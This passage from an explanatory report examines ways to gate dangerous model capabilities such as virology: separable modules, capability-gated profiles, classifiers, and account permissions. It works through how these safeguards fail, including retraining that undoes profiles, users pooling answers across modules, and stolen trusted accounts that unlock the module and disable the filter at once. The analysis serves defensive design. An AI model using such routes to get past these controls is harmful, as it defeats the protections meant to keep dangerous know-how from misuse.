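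In an open-weight release, the developer can delete the virology module, publish the rest and offer the full model to vetted laboratories through its own service. Anyone can then test the published copy for leakage, but there is no way to audit how all the downloaders use it. The release contains no key that could leak, but a module stolen from the hosted service would work with every downloaded copy.

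A permutation key would let the developer publish every weight, as El Feghali and colleagues prefer, but nobody could revoke the key if it leaked.

### Serving and testing many versions

AI chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, so machines reserved for a few laboratories may often be idle. Mixing all users' requests, as Huang and Singh did, is more efficient but puts the module on every machine. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that separate adapters for each role become expensive to run and maintain as the number of roles grows.

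Testing is also harder, because restrictions that work well separately may do damage together. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, divided a model with 1.7 billion parameters into 84 adjustable parts with ten settings each. Every user has a profile that lists the settings, and lower settings leave the model with less to compute with. To combine two profiles, the service takes the lower setting for each part:

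combined setting = min(setting in profile A, setting in profile B)

On held-out test questions, combined profiles usually suppressed restricted subjects at least as well as single ones, but they could damage performance on permitted subjects in ways that tests of the single profiles didn't predict. For example, suppose a model scores the right answer to a permitted question 1 point above the closest wrong one, and each profile cuts that lead by 0.6. The right answer still leads by 0.4 under either profile alone, but trails by 0.2 under both. Vanagas and colleagues observed this effect. Of 92 questions that the model answered correctly under the biology and chemistry profiles separately, it got three wrong under the two combined.

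The search found no usable profile for cybersecurity. Every setting that suppressed the capability enough in the search raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by more than the 10% limit, and the mildest of these settings had no effect on the held-out questions. Users with different modules, such as virology and cybersecurity, can also pool their answers, so the company has to consider groups of users as well as individuals. The profiles restrict only people who send prompts, since anyone who can retrain the weights can undo them.

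### Choosing the categories early

A company can change a classifier's rules after release, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, but a module's boundaries depend on labels the developer chooses before pre-training. If a harmless-looking subject later proves dangerous, the developer can't move it out of the core without retraining the model. An adapter can add new knowledge later, but it can't remove knowledge from the core.

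The two approaches also divide capabilities at different levels of detail. Wybitul's categories separate, for instance, cultivating a pathogen from purifying it, while GRAM's virology module covers a whole field, so anyone with access to the module gets all of it. A developer could use a few broad modules and let classifiers enforce the finer distinctions, though those distinctions would then depend on the classifiers alone.

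### One stolen account can open both layers

Two layers give much less protection when the same credential opens both. Suppose a filter misses 5% of malicious requests, and the model without its module gives a useful answer to 10% of those. If the two failures are independent, then

success with an ordinary account = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

Now suppose that 1% of malicious requests come from stolen trusted accounts, which switch on the module and turn off the filter, and that all of these succeed:

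overall success = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.5%

About two-thirds of the successful requests now come from stolen accounts. Halving the filter's error rate would reduce the total only to about 1.25%, while halving the number of stolen accounts would reduce it to about 1%.

The Mythos incident began with a contractor's genuine access, and in a combined system an account like that could bring the module with it.

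The layers would be less dependent on each other if the company kept some filters on for approved accounts and had a second person approve each project before the module ran. These measures would slow researchers down and wouldn't help if an attacker took over the service that issues permissions. Huang and Singh acknowledge that their guarantee fails if someone compromises the identity service, the routing software or the system that manages saved results.
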